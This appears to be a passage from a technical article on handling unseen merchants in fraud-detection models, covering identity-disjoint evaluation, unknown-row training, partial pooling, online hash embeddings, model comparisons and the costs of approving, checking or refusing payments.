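A random split can also overstate performance more for some methods than for others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers from language models, using questions about scientists. One detector's AUC was 0.904 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.765 when they could not. Another detector's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

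### Separating errors by the amount of history

A single error rate can hide a model that is getting worse for newcomers. The bank can avoid this by grouping test payments by how many training records their merchant had. Here are invented results for two versions of a model:

| Merchant's training records | Share of payments | Error, old version | Error, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12% | 16% |
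| 1–10 | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| More than 10 | 80% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| All | 100% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The new version looks slightly better overall, but its error for unseen merchants has risen by a third. The middle group matters because a merchant with three records has an entry in every table and so passes the membership check, even though the model has learned very little about it.

Fraud is rare, so each group needs many payments. With a fraud rate of 0.6%, 1,000 payments contain about six frauds, and chance could easily make it four or eight. With 50,000 payments, the expected number is 300, give or take 17. For each group, the bank should compare the number of frauds the model predicted with the number that occurred. Accuracy would be misleading, because a model that labels every payment honest would be right 99.4% of the time.

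### Swapping in an invented merchant

A bank can also test how its software handles new merchants before any arrive. The bank takes a sample of real payments, replaces each merchant number with an invented one, and records how much the scores change.

In the four-merchant tree, 700 payments score 0.7% and 300 score 9.3%. If the software sends unseen merchants left, all 1,000 payments score 0.7% after the swap, and the bank, which holds payments scoring above 5%, would hold none. If it sends them right, all 1,000 score 9.3% and the bank would hold every one. Either result would show that the default direction alone decides whether the bank holds a payment from an unseen merchant.

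If the bank repeats the swap with several invented numbers and the scores stay the same, all new merchants probably share one default. If the scores differ, the software is probably hashing the numbers or drawing random embeddings. The bank should run the test on single payments as well as on a large batch, because the numbering fault in older versions of XGBoost appeared mainly when payments arrived one at a time.

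The swap must also reset any columns that depend on the merchant's history. Otherwise, the test creates a merchant with an unknown number but 5,000 earlier payments, which will never occur in practice. The test measures how strong the default is, but not whether it is right, because established merchants may behave differently from new ones.

### Giving the unknown row something to learn from

An unknown row is trained only if some training records use it. Operators can supply such records by grouping rare merchants as "other", as DataRobot does, and treating new merchants as "other" too. *Approaches for Novel Categories* points out that this lets an existing model handle new values without refitting, though it may not be the best way to extract information about them.

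Taboola's engineers found that rare items are a poor stand-in for new ones. An item may be rare because it did badly and the recommender stopped showing it. The unknown row is then trained on items that did badly, and every new item gets their low estimates. According to Taboola, these estimates keep new items off the page, as happened to the new video in the earlier example.

Their remedy is to mask identities at random. In each round of training, the model first trains on all the data with the real item IDs, then trains again on a random set of examples whose item IDs have been replaced with the unknown value. The row for the unknown value is therefore trained on ordinary items, and known items lose none of their own training examples. Rare items still get the unknown value, to keep the model from memorising noise.

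To test this, the engineers replaced every item ID with the unknown value and measured the squared error of the predictions. The error was 15% lower than when they had masked a random set of examples only once, before training. The test treated established items as new, so it shows that the unknown row had become better at representing the average item, which may differ from a new one. The engineers did not report how random masking compares with grouping rare values.

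The fraud rate that the unknown row learns depends on which payments the bank masks. If the bank masks a random 10% of the payments in the four-merchant file, it masks about 40 from 8801, 30 from 8802, 20 from 8803 and 10 from 8804, and the row learns their combined rate of 3.3%. If it masks whole merchants, each with equal weight, the row learns the average merchant's rate of 5.4%. Masking each merchant's first few payments should match what the model will face even more closely, because each merchant was new when it took those payments.

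### Starting from similar merchants

New merchants that share an unknown row all get the same prediction unless other columns tell them apart. The bank usually knows a new merchant's city and line of business and can use them to choose a better starting point. Buckets based on similar features work on the same principle, as do the semantic IDs used in recommender systems.

*EmbeddingTree* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for merchants. The researchers, who work at Visa, used embeddings derived from data on 70 million merchants and 260 million customers. Their software builds a tree that repeatedly splits the merchants by whichever feature best separates their embeddings. In an example with four American cities, the tree split the merchants by location first. Within Los Angeles, the type of business then separated the embeddings best, but in another city the number of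 transactions did.

A new merchant follows the branches that match its features until it reaches a group of similar merchants. The average of their embeddings becomes its starting embedding. If three cafés in the same city have the embeddings (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 4), a new café there starts at (3, 2). Practitioners who used the tool suggested this, but the paper doesn't report how much it improves predictions.

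Another of the paper's examples shows how it could go wrong. One group of 471 merchants in Los Angeles split into two clear clusters because most merchants in one took payments through Square and those in the other did not. The group's average would lie between the clusters and might resemble neither. Branches based on transaction count are also a problem, because a new merchant always starts with few transactions, even if it will soon have many.

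### How much should a few records count?

After a new merchant's first few payments, using only the merchant's own average is risky because the bank still has little evidence about it. *High cardinality predictors for #TidyTuesday museums in the UK* (Silge, 2022) shows the problem with museums. It replaces each museum's subject with a number from a small model that predicts whether museums are accredited. For archaeology, the number is −15.6 on a logarithmic scale, or a chance of about one in six million, probably because the few archaeology museums in the training data all had the same outcome.

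*Partial pooling* avoids such extremes by combining a group's own average with the average of all groups. The weight of the group's own average depends on how many records it has and on how much groups differ from one another:

weight = n / (n + within-group variance / between-group variance).

Here *n* is the number of records. Variance measures spread, and its square root is the typical distance from the average. Suppose the average payment across all cafés is €30. The cafés' own averages have a variance of 4, so they are typically about €2 from the overall average. Payments within one café have a variance of 16, so they are typically about €4 from that café's average. The weight is then n / (n + 16/4), or n / (n + 4).

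For a café with no payments, the weight is 0, so the prediction is €30. If its first four payments average €36, the weight is 4/8, or 0.5, and the prediction is €33, halfway between the two averages.

The formula is the same as for smoothed target encoding with *m* equal to 4, but here the amount of smoothing comes from the data instead of a manual setting.

Partial pooling also gives a measure of uncertainty. The café's true average has a remaining variance of 1 / (1/4 + n/16), and the variance of the next payment is that figure plus 16:

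| Payments on record | Weight of the café's own average | Variance of its true average | Variance of the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 18 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 16.15 |

If the amounts follow a bell curve, the next payment at a new café should be within about €8.80 of €30 in 95% of cases. After four payments, the next should be within about €8.30 of €33. The uncertainty hardly shrinks because most of it comes from differences between customers of the same café.

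The result is very different if we swap the two variances. With a variance of 16 between cafés and 4 within each one, the variance for a new café is still 20, but it falls to about 4.9 after four payments. The café's own average then has a weight of 0.94. Newness matters most when identities differ a lot from one another and each one is consistent.

The method assumes that new cafés come from the same population as the old ones. If fraudsters prefer newly opened merchants, the overall average is the wrong starting point. The bank can replace it with the average for merchants in their first month, or for new merchants of the same type.

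### Updating the model more often

Frequent updates shorten the time an identity stays unseen. The data on visits in ten US cities showed how quickly a model falls behind without them. In *New values in categorical variables during prediction*, a thread on DataRobot's forum, a reply to halonest recommends retraining once new categories are common enough to hurt the model's results.

A model can also learn from each new batch of records without being retrained from scratch, but this can damage what it has already learned. Suppose merchants 8802 and 8842 share an embedding because their numbers hash to the same bucket. If 8842 turns out to be fraudulent, an update raises both merchants' fraud scores.

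*Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (Li, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2025) proposes a remedy that resembles partial pooling. The method stores each number in an embedding as a mean and a variance. A number already fitted to a lot of data has a small variance and changes little with new data, while one fitted to little data can change a lot.

In a simplified version of the method, suppose a new record points to a value of 3, with a variance of 1. A fresh entry with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 moves halfway, to 1.5. A well-trained entry with an average of 2 and a variance of 0.01 moves only to 2.01. The method also combines several hashed rows for each merchant, as Airbnb's model does.

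Researchers at Amazon Web Services measured how much less accurate a model is on categories it hasn't seen. They divided the categories in two public datasets into groups with no values in common, then tested the model on each group before and after it had learned from that group. Accuracy improved significantly. They also proved that exact updating gives the same result as training on all the data at once, in whatever order the records arrive. The practical method uses an approximation, so the proof doesn't fully apply to it. In their experiments, the method needed as little as 2% to 4% of the memory of a table with a row for every value.

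No model update can help with a merchant's first payment. Updates also depend on knowing which earlier payments were fraudulent, and victims may take weeks to complain. Frequent updates therefore help a recommender, which gets clicks within minutes, more than they help a bank.

### Which models cope best with new groups?

The broadest recent comparison is *Beyond IID* (2026), which tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Three were tabular foundation models, and the others included linear models, tree models and neural networks trained separately on each dataset. Eighteen of the datasets had identity-disjoint tests, where a model had to work in a new hospital or country, for example. Another 21 had time-based tests.

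The foundation models did very well on small datasets with random splits but less well on new groups. A further analysis added a fourth foundation model and ranked 28 versions of the models on each dataset. After adjusting for dataset size and other differences, the best foundation model ranked about six places lower when the groups were new. The uncertainty range for that drop is about three to nine places, so the drop is well supported.

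The best method is much less certain. RealMLP, a neural network, had the best average rank on these datasets, but only 18 of the 351 pairs of methods differed reliably. The comparison also favoured the traditional models, because the researchers tuned them for each dataset and combined several versions, but used the foundation models unchanged.

CatBoost, the tree library that encodes categories by their average outcome, ranked first on datasets with a column of more than 50 categories. This may not be a good reason to choose it for merchant numbers, because many of those datasets were also very large, and foundation models do badly on large datasets. After the analysis adjusted for dataset size, columns with many categories no longer made a significant difference to the foundation models' rank.

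The researchers also tested ways to handle the identity column. By default, they drop it when each record has its own outcome. When a whole group shares one outcome, such as whether a customer defaults, they replace the column with summaries of the group's records, much as the winners of the fraud competition did. Both choices helped on average. One foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, did much better without this preparation, so its results on new groups probably understate how well it can perform.

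Because the researchers removed the identity column, the comparison mainly shows how well the remaining columns work for new groups, not which model has the best default for merchant 8842. A bank could use the finding by training a second model without merchant numbers and switching to it whenever the membership check finds a new merchant. The bank would still have to test whether this works better than a well-trained unknown row.

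How a team tunes its model also matters. The linear and LightGBM models did significantly better when the researchers chose settings using validation data with new groups or later dates instead of a random split. A random split favors settings that suit known merchants, even if those settings worsen the default for new ones.

### Approve, check or refuse?

Once the bank has a reasonable estimate of the risk, it has to decide how to handle a new customer's payment. Suppose the fraud risk is 0.6%, as in the earlier example of new accounts, a fraud costs the bank €200, and an honest payment earns it €5. The bank can also ask the customer to pass an extra check, such as a code sent by phone, which costs €0.50 and stops 80% of fraud.

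The average cost of each choice is:

- approve: 0.006 × 200 = €1.20
- refuse: 0.994 × 5 = €4.97
- check: 0.50 + 0.006 × 0.2 × 200 = €0.74

The check is cheapest, and refusing the payment is by far the most expensive choice. The ranking changes with the risk:

| Fraud risk | Approve | Refuse | Check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.20 | €5.00 | €0.54 | Approve |
| 0.6% | €1.20 | €4.97 | €0.74 | Check |
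| 2% | €4.00 | €4.90 | €1.30 | Check |
| 11% | €22.00 | €4.45 | €4.90 | Refuse |

An established account in the earlier example has the lowest risk, and a new account with a strong warning sign has the highest. An established account with the same sign has a risk of 2%. With these costs, the bank should approve payments with a risk below about 0.31% and refuse those above 10%. If no check is available, it should approve payments with a risk below about 2.4% and refuse the rest.

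A default alone can therefore determine the decision. In the one-hot example, choosing a different reference merchant raised 8842's score from 0.5% to 12%, which here would change the best choice from a check to a refusal. For unseen merchants, the bank would do better to use the fraud rate it has measured among earlier newcomers.

At a risk of 0.6%, the check is worth using only if it costs less than €0.96, so a twenty-minute review by an employee would be far too expensive. Approval is also cheaper if the check stops less than about 42% of fraud, or if the payment is small enough that a fraud would cost less than about €104.

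The calculation assumes that every honest customer completes the check. If 5% of them give up, the bank loses another €0.25 per payment on average, which raises the cost of the check to €0.99. If more than about 9% give up, approval is cheaper. Refusal can also cost more than one payment's margin, because a new customer may never return. If that customer would have brought in €50 over time, refusing costs €49.70 on average.

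Refusals also prevent the bank from learning whether its estimate was right. At a risk of 11%, the check costs only €0.45 more than a refusal, so the bank could send a random sample of these payments to the check instead. A sample of 300 would cost about €135 extra. If the estimate is right, about 33 of the 300 should be fraudulent. If only 15 are, the true risk is closer to 5%, and the bank has been refusing customers it should have checked.
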